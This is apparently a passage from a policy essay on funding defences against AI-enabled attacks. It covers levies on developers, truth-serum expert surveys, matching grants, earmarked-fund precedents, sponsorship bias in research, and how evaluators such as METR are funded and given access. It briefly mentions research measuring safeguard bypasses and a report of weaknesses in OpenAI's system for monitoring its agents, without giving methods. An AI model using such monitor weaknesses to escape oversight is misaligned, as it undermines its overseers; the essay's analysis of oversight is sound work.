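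The indemnity would be worthless in the worst cases, because a government destroyed by a disaster could not compensate the victims. Trout accepts this, and regards the programme as a Pigouvian tax as well as insurance. The programme would also have an expiry date, so that legislators would have to review it.

### Paying experts for honest answers

Trout would score the survey with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn money if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

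score for an answer = ln(share who gave it ÷ average prediction of that share)

Suppose the survey asks 100 experts whether the yearly chance of a disaster is above 0.5 percent. Forty answer yes, but the average prediction was that 25 would. A yes scores ln(40 ÷ 25), or 0.470, and a no scores ln(60 ÷ 75), or −0.223. At $1,000 a point, each expert who answered yes gains $470 and each who answered no loses $223. A second score rewards experts for accurately predicting how many would answer yes.

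The scoring rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. For example, an expert who privately believes the risk is high will expect that view to be more common than the average person predicts, and so will expect a truthful yes to score well. This holds only if the expert believes that enough of the others are honest too.

Collusion can defeat the method. Suppose 20 of the 100 respondents work for developers and agree to answer no while predicting that 90 percent will answer yes. If 40 percent of the other 80 honestly answer yes, they make up 32 percent of all respondents. The false predictions also raise the average prediction, which the method calculates as a geometric average, to about 32 percent. A yes answer then earns nothing, while a no earns about $305. Each colluder loses roughly $970 for an inaccurate prediction, which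 is a trivial amount to a company facing a $20 million fee.

Trout would fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers, and ensure that independent experts far outnumber developers. Trout would also ban participants from polling experts just before the survey, since they could then predict the answers without revealing anything they knew. These precautions are reasonable, but some independent experts hope to work for a developer, and others want AI development to slow down and might collude to exaggerate the risk.

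A developer acting alone also has a reason to report a low estimate. If the fee used the average of 50 estimates, and one developer reported zero instead of 1 percent, the average would fall by 0.02 percentage points. On a $100 billion loss, that would save the developer $20 million. One of Trout's solutions, which would be expensive, is to raise the rewards for honesty until they exceed such savings.

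The other solution is to ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, so that its answers affect only its competitors' fees. Trout describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma. All the developers would save money by agreeing to report low risks, but each could raise its competitors' costs by breaking the agreement. This is a better solution, though it gives each developer a reason to exaggerate the risk. And a handful of companies that answer the same survey every year might learn to keep their estimates low without making an agreement that a regulator could punish.

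The evidence for the method is thin. Trout says the available studies fit the theory but that it needs more tests. The study cited for the truth serum appeared in a marketing journal, and success with ordinary opinions would not show that experts can estimate the odds of an unprecedented disaster. The scoring never compares answers with what happens, so experts get paid for a mistake if most of them share it and more of them share it than anyone predicted. The survey could usefully reveal what experts believe, but a legislature would still be taxing companies based on beliefs that nobody can check.

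### Matching money for safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to support safety research, which developers need to lower their future fees. Because this research is a public good, Trout would fund it by quadratic matching, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl described in 2019. Developers choose projects to support, and the government adds money to each project according to how many developers contribute to it.

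project's total = (sum of the square roots of the contributions)²

| Contributions | Project receives, $ million | Government's part, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $4 million | 4 | 0 |
| Two developers give $2 million each | 8 | 4 |
| Four developers give $1 million each | 16 | 12 |

Suppose four developers would each gain 25 cents from every dollar spent on a project. Together they gain a dollar, so the dollar is just worth spending, but none of them would spend it alone. With four equal contributions, an extra dollar from one developer adds about four dollars to the project, so that developer gets its dollar back.

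Such generous public funding also invites fraud. A developer that divided its $4 million among four front organisations would collect $12 million of public money. Two developers could also agree to support each other's favourite projects. Trout acknowledges both problems. Regulators could monitor a few large companies more easily than an anonymous crowd, but a few companies can also collude more easily.

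The matching could cost more than the fees bring in. If the four developers each gave $50 million to one project, the government would owe $600 million in matching funds. With $400 million in fees, it would have to find the other $200 million elsewhere or reduce the match, which would lead developers to contribute less.

The main drawback for hospitals is that matching money depends on what developers choose to fund. Research that would protect hospitals without lowering any developer's fee would probably attract no contributions, and so no matching money. Trout would also let the fees support other public programmes, but sets no amount for them.

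### A third of the research budget

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with 23 co-authors, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper circulated as a draft in October 2023 and appeared in *Science* in May 2024. The research would include tools to detect and resist AI-enabled attacks, but the proposal did not require companies to pay for a hospital's new software.

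A third of a developer's research spending can now be billions of dollars. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, against revenue of $13.07 billion, according to leaked accounts described in TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). A third of that spending is $6.4 billion, while 3 percent of the revenue is $0.39 billion. OpenAI spent another $8.6 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026, according to documents it gave its shareholders, reported in 龙's *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (2026). A third of that would be half of the quarter's revenue. However, a company could meet the call by moving researchers between projects, whereas a levy takes money out of the company.

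For Anthropic, the nearest figure to a research budget is the $9.9 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that this is close to $40 billion a year. It is a poor substitute because it includes the cost of running models for customers and leaves out researchers' pay. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, which would make a fraction easier to check. Developers could still argue over what counts as safety, since training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

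### What developers could pay

Anthropic's figures come from an amended filing for its share offering, described in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI has made no such public filing. Its revenue figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, and its operating loss from *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Both OpenAI figures trace back to what the company told investors.

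| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 | 10.0 |
| Operating loss | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| A 3% charge on revenue | 0.51 | 0.30 |

At that pace the two companies would take in $108 billion a year. A $1 billion levy would cost them a little under 1 percent of revenue, and a 3 percent charge on revenue would raise $3.2 billion. A tax on operating profit would have raised nothing from either company that quarter.

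Anthropic and OpenAI could afford the 3 percent charge despite their losses, as long as investors keep supporting them. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than the charge would have, and it ended September with $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. It has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

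A fixed percentage is hard to plan around when revenue is this volatile. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion a year earlier, when a 3 percent charge would have raised $42 million instead of $510 million. The law should also base the charge on past revenue rather than projections. In October OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. That gap would change a 3 percent charge by $600 million.

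### What defence costs

Published cost estimates for defences are mostly older and cover much more than AI. In January 2025 the US health department estimated that its proposed security rules would cost hospitals, insurers and other health organisations about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four, an average of $6.6 billion a year over the five years. A 2021 White House plan put the cost of better pandemic defences, including faster vaccines and tests, at $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, or roughly $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year.

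Together these programmes would cost $13 billion to $16 billion a year. A 3 percent charge on Anthropic and OpenAI would cover between a fifth and a quarter of that. The charge may be about right or far too much, because neither estimate separates out the need that AI created. Hospitals ran insecure software and countries lacked vaccines long before frontier models existed. The £130 million that Britain has set aside for AI cyber defence relates more directly to AI, but it is the amount ministers decided to spend, not an estimate of what defenders need.

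Nobody seems to have published cost estimates for several needs. These include paying enough open-source maintainers to handle AI-generated reports on every important project, helping small water utilities install patches within hours instead of days, and restoring hospitals after AI-assisted attacks. There also seems to be no published estimate of how much AI adds to the cost of detecting an engineered outbreak. AI has probably raised these costs more than most, so the first year's levy would have to be provisional, and the legislature could correct it once hospitals and utilities had sent in their bills.

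## Whether earmarked money is spent on its purpose

Earmarking a levy, which means reserving its revenue for one purpose by law, doesn't guarantee that anyone will spend the money. American nuclear power plants paid into a fund for three decades so that the government would bury their spent fuel, but most of the fuel is still at the plants. Another American fund, which oil companies paid into by the barrel, has helped pay for the response to spills since the 1990s.

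### The Nuclear Waste Fund

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to start taking spent fuel from power plants by January 31, 1998. In return, utilities paid a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour their reactors generated, and passed the cost on to their customers. For a large reactor running 90 percent of the time, the fee came to about $7.9 million a year. The whole industry paid roughly $750 million a year, according to Hill Heat's *Nuclear Spent Fuel Policy* (2026), which reproduces a memo for a House hearing.

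In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only candidate for a permanent nuclear waste burial site. The Department of Energy applied for a licence in 2008, but two years later the Obama administration abandoned the project, citing Nevada's opposition, and dismantled the office that ran it. Congress has provided no new money for the project since fiscal 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026).

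The obstacle seems to have been more political than technical. Haley Zaremba (2026) reports in *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste and Nowhere to Put It* that staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later found that the Yucca Mountain site would meet the safety standards, and that Finland has licensed its own burial site. The commission still has a little of the fund's money for licensing Yucca Mountain. It spent $376 in June 2025, according to its *Nuclear Waste Fund Expenditures* (2025).

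Utilities kept paying the fee after the Yucca Mountain project stopped. In November 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Energy could not charge them for disposal while it had no viable alternative to Yucca Mountain (*National Ass'n of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy*, Environmental Law Reporter, 2013). The department had tried to justify the fee with a range of possible costs that the judges called "so large as to be absolutely useless" (*Nuclear Waste Fund Fee Suspended*, 2013). The department stopped collecting the fee in May 2014.

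The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* gives the totals up to September 2025.

| 1983 to 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Payments from commercial nuclear plants | 21.8 |
| Government payments for military waste | 3.8 |
| Interest and other investment income | 37.3 |
| Spending | −11.5 |
| Balance | 51.4 |

In fiscal 2025 the fund earned $1.95 billion, while the waste programme spent $22 million. The department keeps the balance in Treasury securities, which lends the money to the rest of the government. Each year's fees therefore reduced the Treasury's borrowing from other lenders, and building a repository would have increased that borrowing. Any government that wants a smaller deficit this year has a reason to collect such a fee and put off the spending.

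The utilities had contracts with the department, and when it missed the 1998 deadline they sued for the cost of storing the fuel themselves. By September 2025 they had received $12.2 billion, more than the waste programme had ever spent. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 DOE Agency Financial Report* (2025) estimates that another $38.6 billion to $44.3 billion will follow, which would bring the damages paid by taxpayers to about as much as the fund now holds.

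The government pays damages for not having a repository from the Judgment Fund, a permanent account of taxpayers' money, rather than from the Nuclear Waste Fund. Congress has to vote before anyone can spend the Nuclear Waste Fund on a repository, but the damages need no new vote, so legislators have little reason to hurry.

The $51 billion is still legally reserved for waste, however. In January 2026 the department invited states to host new nuclear sites, which could include waste burial, and by September it had signed preliminary agreements with six. If one of them accepts a repository, the money will be very useful. Spent fuel can also stay in storage for decades, but a hospital can't wait that long to have its software patched.

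### Paying first and billing later

Congress created the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund in 1986 and gave it its main powers in 1990, after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. The Coast Guard runs the fund and can use it immediately after a spill to pay for the response and compensate people with valid claims. The government then bills the company responsible and puts the money it recovers back into the fund. The fund also covers costs above the legal limit on a company's liability.

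A permanent law lets the Coast Guard draw up to $150 million a year from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund without waiting for Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Congress also limited what the fund can pay for any one spill, to stop a single disaster from emptying it. Congress raised that limit from $1 billion to $1.5 billion in a defence bill for fiscal 2023.

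The largest test came in 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon disaster released more than 100 million gallons of oil from a BP well. GAO found that by October 12 the fund's managers had billed the responsible companies $581 million for government work, and that BP had repaid $518 million, or 89 percent. *Government rapidly depleting Deepwater Horizon cleanup fund, GAO finds* (Government Executive, 2011) reports that the fund had paid out more than $626 million by May 2011.

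The limit on what the fund could pay for each spill almost became a problem even though BP was paying, because money counted towards the limit even after BP had repaid it. If the fund had given agencies $1 billion and BP had repaid $900 million, the fund would be only $100 million poorer, but the agencies couldn't claim any more. GAO suggested that Congress consider counting only the amount that nobody had repaid.

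BP was also unusually able to pay. It and the other companies involved spent about $67 billion in 2018 dollars, mostly outside the fund. If a small company had caused the same spill and gone bankrupt, the fund, at its current limit, would have covered about 2 percent of that amount.

The oil spill fund has paid out more than it has recovered, and the tax has covered the difference, according to SAFETY4SEA's *Improved controls needed for oil spill removal disbursements*. An AI fund would probably depend much more on its levy, because an attack is harder to trace to a developer than an oil slick is to a ship or a well. If a fund spent $100 million on emergency help for hospitals and recovered $10 million from developers, the levy would have to supply the other $90 million.

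The tax has been less dependable than the fund. It started at 5 cents a barrel in 1990, lapsed from 1995 until 2006 and again for 2019, and expired at the end of 2025, when the rate was 9 cents, according to the IRS, the federal tax agency. The fund survived these gaps because it had savings. Its balance was down to $485 million in fiscal 2006 but reached $9.6 billion by the end of fiscal 2024. It earned $362 million in interest that year, more than it had recently been spending. Some people would see that as a good reason to leave the tax off, while others would want a larger reserve in case of another spill like Deepwater Horizon.

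The IRS decided in 2011 that the tax did not apply to crude oil from oil sands, although the fund pays to clean up spills of it. An AI levy would have a similar gap if foreign developers of open-weight models paid nothing.

### When a levy replaces public money

A government can spend all of a levy on its intended purpose and still increase total spending on that purpose by much less than the levy raises. Suppose it already spends $800 million a year from general taxes on security for hospitals and water utilities, and a new levy raises $1 billion for the same purpose. The treasury then cuts its own contribution to $200 million. Auditors could trace every dollar of the levy to a hospital or a utility, but total spending has risen by only $400 million, to $1.2 billion, which is 40 cents for each dollar of levy.

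gain for defence = levy × (1 − share displaced)

At that rate, a levy would have to raise $1.25 billion to give defenders an extra $500 million. The displaced money goes to other public services or lower taxes. People who mainly want developers to pay instead of taxpayers might accept this, but anyone who supported the levy to make hospitals safer would be disappointed.

The 60 percent figure is invented, but the EPA has already used Superfund's restored taxes to replace annual appropriations. Earmarked money would probably displace the most public spending where governments already spend a lot, and the least in work such as maintaining curl, which receives little public money.

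A legislature can forbid replacement by requiring the treasury to keep spending at least as much as before. The choice of baseline matters, because security budgets would probably have grown anyway. If the $800 million would have grown by 10 percent a year without a levy, the third year looks like this:

| $ million | General taxes | Levy | Total | Added by the levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levy | 1,065 | 0 | 1,065 | |
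| Levy, with general spending held at $800 million | 800 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 735 |
| Levy, with general spending rising 10% a year | 1,065 | 1,000 | 2,065 | 1,000 |

The rule in the second row lets the treasury save $265 million without making a cut. The rule in the third row prevents this, but nobody can know what the budget would have been, and in a recession the treasury might have to cut school funding to keep up the required spending on security. A later legislature could repeal either rule.

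Hospitals can also use grants to replace their own spending. A hospital that had budgeted $40,000 for new software and then receives a $40,000 grant for it may spend its own money on something else. Developers that pay a levy might give defenders fewer credits, although many defenders would gladly take cash instead.

Officials may also prefer to spend on things people can see, such as a new laboratory, rather than on less visible work, such as replacing a water utility's old server. This preference is harder to prove than an unspent balance. But Glasswing found far more flaws than maintainers have fixed, so a fund that reported only the number of scans it had paid for could look successful while most of the flaws remained unfixed.

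An earmarked fund may also be much too small. In September 2025 the fund for cleaning up America's old uranium enrichment plants had $1.1 billion of assets and about $31 billion of liabilities, according to the Department of Energy.

### Rules for releasing the money

Automatic release is the most useful feature of the oil fund to copy. With a levy of $1 billion a year, the law could automatically send $800 million to routine defence and set aside $200 million for emergencies. Ignoring interest, the reserve would reach $1 billion after five years, and the levy could then drop to $800 million. The law could also suspend the levy whenever routine money went unspent for two years, so that developers wouldn't have to go to court as the utilities did.

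Releasing the money automatically would not have opened Yucca Mountain, because Nevada would still have objected. Spending on defence against AI-enabled attacks should be harder to block, because the money would go to thousands of hospitals, utilities and software projects, and none of them could stop spending on the others.

A fund that nobody has to renew can go on paying for useless work. An expiry date would force a review, but the oil and Superfund taxes both lapsed for years after reaching theirs. A legislature could instead leave the levy in place and make only the spending rules expire every three years.

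Someone also has to be responsible for the spending. The oil fund has a dedicated office in the Coast Guard. The nuclear programme had one too, until the administration dismantled it, so a law that names a spending body should also make that body hard to abolish. Recipients could have contracts, as the utilities did. A hospital with a signed five-year grant could then sue for late payments. Any damages should come out of the agency's own budget, so that it loses money when it pays late.

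A published list of eligible defences would make it harder to divert the money. The list might include replacing unsupported software, keeping backups offline, paying maintainers and monitoring for outbreaks. Hospitals could plan around it without guessing what officials wanted. But a list written in January might omit the repair that is most urgent in June, so the agency would need to revise it often and reserve perhaps a tenth of the money for unforeseen threats.

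### When cash is not what defenders lack

Even when money arrives on time, an agency can't do much with it without enough staff. In May 2026, about 45 percent of posts were vacant at the federal office that cleans up nuclear waste, after the Trump administration had offered staff several rounds of deferred resignation, according to Acharya (2026), *Congressional watchdog raises alarm over staff shortage at DOE nuclear waste cleanup office*.

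An AI levy could run into a similar shortage. Suppose hospitals and utilities employ 10,000 security engineers at $150,000 a year each, or $1.5 billion in all. A levy adds $500 million for hiring, but employers can find only 500 more qualified people in the first year. If they spend all the money, average pay rises to about $190,000, and they get 5 percent more engineers for a third more spending. Higher pay should eventually attract more people into the field, but training them takes time.

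Sharing staff would help sooner. A small water utility can't hire a $150,000-a-year engineer with a $50,000 grant. If twenty utilities share one, each needs $7,500 a year, and 500 engineers could cover 10,000 utilities for $75 million a year. Each utility would get about two and a half weeks of the engineer's time a year, which might be enough to install urgent patches and check backups but not to replace old control systems.

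Maintainers' time is harder to buy when they are volunteers with other jobs. A one-year grant probably won't persuade someone to leave a permanent job, but a five-year salary might. The fund could also pay people to remove duplicate reports, as Athena does, and to test patches.

Purchasing can also be slow. If a hospital needs 18 months to choose and install a system, a grant that expires after 12 will lead it to buy whatever it can get quickly. Congress has avoided this problem in the small appropriation for overseeing the Nuclear Waste Fund by keeping the money available until the department spends it, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. An AI fund could use the same rule and negotiate prices with several suppliers in advance, so that hospitals don't each have to run a tender. The rule also makes it easier to leave money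 idle, so the agency should publish how long hospitals and utilities take to install urgent patches, as well as how much it has spent.

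## Who controls safety research that industry pays for

Some of the money developers contribute will pay for research and testing, such as measuring how often criminals can get past a model's safeguards. Developers have a financial interest in the results, because a bad result could delay a release or increase their levy. Drug companies are in a similar position, and researchers have spent about 25 years measuring how industry funding affects medical findings.

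### What sponsorship does to results

Most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, so researchers can compare how often industry-sponsored trials and other trials favour the product. In 2017 Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 of these comparisons, covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Cochrane reported the differences as risk ratios, which here means the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given outcome divided by the share of other studies with that outcome.

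| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, a ratio of 1.34 would mean that 67 percent of the sponsored ones did. The evidence on harms is unclear because the interval in the third row runs from well below 1 to well above it. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, based on 48 papers, found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harms.

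Part of the gap may not be due to bias, since companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. That doesn't easily explain the last row, where sponsored studies more often drew conclusions that their results did not support. Sponsored trials did no worse on most standard checks of method, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient got. The bias probably comes from choices that those checks miss, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of the old one, or not publishing a disappointing trial.

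Sharing the cost with other funders may reduce the effect. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined prominent trials with at least some industry funding. Of the trials industry paid for entirely, 92 percent favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those where it shared the cost. Trials with several funders may also address harder questions, so funding may not explain all of the difference.

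### The tobacco industry's research councils

In January 1954, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette manufacturers promised in hundreds of newspapers to pay for independent research into smoking and health. They set up a committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, with a board of outside scientists to choose the grants.

Much of the work was respectable science, but a lot of it had little to do with whether cigarettes cause disease. The industry's lawyers also selected "special projects", which bypassed the scientific board and often supported researchers who might testify for the companies. The council closed after the legal settlements of 1998. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used the council in a decades-long scheme to deceive the public about smoking.

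Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the effect of tobacco money in a 1998 study of 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 articles by authors with ties to the industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The quality of the articles did not explain the difference.

A sponsor can mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing which research to fund. An AI developer could pay excellent researchers to study how well its safeguards stop amateurs, but fund no research on what an expert could do with a stolen copy of the model. Every published result would be true, but a hospital that relied on them would still underestimate the danger.

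### The Health Effects Institute

American regulators and carmakers used to distrust each other's research on exhaust fumes. In 1980 they created the Health Effects Institute, whose core funding has traditionally come half from the EPA and half from vehicle makers. One committee of scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews the results and publishes a commentary with each report. The institute publishes both welcome and unwelcome results, and takes no position on how the government should respond.

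Its hardest test was the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers followed more than 8,000 adults in six American cities. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, after allowing for smoking and other differences. When the EPA used the study to support strict new limits on fine particles, industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

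The Health Effects Institute had the results checked without publishing anyone's medical records. It chose a separate team, led by Daniel Krewski at the University of Ottawa, and Harvard gave that team the data. In 2000 the team reported almost the same difference in death rates as Harvard had. It also analysed the data in many other ways, and found that the link between pollution and death rates was weaker among better-educated people. Critics could still argue about the limits, but it became much harder to argue that Harvard had miscalculated.

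The institute's weakness is that neither sponsor has to keep paying. An administration that wants looser pollution limits has a reason to cut the EPA's half, and the carmakers might then stop paying theirs.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund through membership dues. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate it from 1 (best) to 5.

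An operator can't easily ignore a bad rating or leave INPO over it. As Trout points out, the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO. The insurer also bases premiums partly on ratings, so operators of poorly run plants pay more. And every operator knows that one serious accident could turn the public against all of them.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1996), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how far this power can go. In 1987 regulators shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had repeatedly warned the owner, Philadelphia Electric, about the plant. Still dissatisfied with management's response, it then took the unusual step of sharing its warnings with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The chief executive and chief operating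 officer lost their jobs.

INPO is good evidence that inspectors can be tough on the companies that pay them if those companies can't leave. But it exists to improve plants rather than to inform the public, and it normally keeps its reports confidential. A similar body for AI might make developers more careful while telling hospitals almost nothing about the attacks they should prepare for.

### Britain's gambling levy

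Britain recently replaced voluntary funding from gambling companies with a compulsory levy. Previously, companies had to give something towards research, prevention and treatment to keep their licences, but there was no minimum, and a few reportedly gave £1. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that commissioned research and treatment. Some academics refused the industry's money, and NHS England stopped accepting it in 2022, partly because patients were uncomfortable with treatment that gambling companies had paid for.

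The government concluded that the voluntary system was unpredictable and not independent enough. Since April 2025, every licensed operator has had to pay between 0.1 and 1.1 percent of its gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win. Online betting companies and online casinos pay 1.1 percent, while betting shops and physical casinos pay 0.5 percent. An online company that keeps £200 million of its customers' money owes £2.2 million.

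Half of Britain's gambling levy goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. If the levy raises the £100 million a year that ministers expected, researchers get £20 million a year. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, now commissions most of that research, and gambling operators have no say in it. The charity GambleAware announced that it would close by March 2026.

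The research programme began only in 2025, so it is too early to compare its findings with those from the voluntary period. The levy already resolves the academics' main objection, because gambling companies can't choose the researchers or stop paying them. Some conflict of interest remains, because the government also collects taxes from gambling.

### Who pays the people who test AI

AI evaluators have very different rules about taking developers' money. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their models, does not accept funding from AI companies, and says it also can't take donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. Its rules used to be less strict. In an undated forum post, elizabethbarnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from some of those employees, though not senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less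 than half of its funding.

The stricter rule has not stopped METR from growing. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Its supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and AISI. Some of these donors care a great deal about AI risk, so a sceptic might suspect a bias towards overstating it. Less well-known evaluators may find it much harder to raise money this way.

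Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes the opposite approach and asks developers to pay the market price for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out any fee that depends on the result. Apollo also refuses other grants or investments from companies that it tests or expects to test, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a particular result, but the developer can still choose not to hire Apollo again after an unfavourable one.

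Anthropic's largest arrangement is harder to defend. In September it agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to put evaluators inside Anthropic, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government money would be better but that neither existed yet. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out the principle that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, a standard Accenture does not seem to meet.

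The OpenAI Foundation wants to strengthen independent institutions that evaluate models, as Zaremba explains, but it would be a poor sponsor for tests of OpenAI's own models because it controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The foundation also holds much of its wealth in OpenAI shares. If it held $100 billion of them and a critical report cut their price by 1 percent, it would lose $1 billion. The conflict of interest is much smaller when the foundation pays for work such as detecting disease outbreaks.

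The AI Safety Fund is somewhat more independent of any one developer because several companies and philanthropists pay into it. At its launch in 2023, an outside non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered it, and its advisory committee included both independent experts and people from AI companies. Pooling the money makes it harder for a developer to pick a friendly researcher to test its model, but the same few companies decide whether to contribute more.

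### Working inside the companies

Evaluators need access as well as money, and only developers can grant that access. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team access much like an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but it also decides what belongs in them. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

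The first large report under this relationship appeared three weeks later. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

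Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, not only the categories in its October announcement. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe in general terms what was missing.

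Anthropic's reason is serious, since a report that helped competitors catch up could make everyone less safe. But a company would also give this reason if the evidence were merely embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which is true. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it a good candidate for the kind of reanalysis the Health Effects Institute organised for the Six Cities data. A second team, chosen by neither METR nor Anthropic, could examine the same evidence in confidence and publish whether it reached the same estimate.

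METR has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. It found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

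OpenAI says it has let outside teams test its models before release since GPT-4, using methods the teams choose. Access to its internal systems is more recent. In October, after three weeks of testing, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, reported several weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

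Critics doubt that such arrangements can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. METR's published criticisms suggest that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but they don't resolve the concern about authority, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't turn away its government examiners.

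An evaluator can become dependent on a developer without taking any money. If Anthropic withdrew its access, METR would lose the internal data and unreleased models that make its reports valuable, and no donor could replace them. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it designed the exercise and which redactions it contested. Free tokens increase the dependence, because an evaluator that relies on them would need a large sum to replace them.

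### Safeguards, from strongest to weakest

If an evaluator tests several developers' models and publishes a damaging report about one of them, that developer's power to retaliate depends on how the industry's money reaches the evaluator. The strongest protection is a compulsory charge paid into a common pool, as in the British gambling levy.

| How the evaluator gets its money | What the developer can withdraw next year |
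|---|---|
| The developer has a yearly contract worth $6 million | $6 million |
| The developer supplies 30% of a voluntary pool that pays for all the work | $3 million |
| The developer has paid five years of its $6 million contract in advance | Nothing until the five years are over |
| A levy pays for all the work | Nothing, unless the legislature changes the law |

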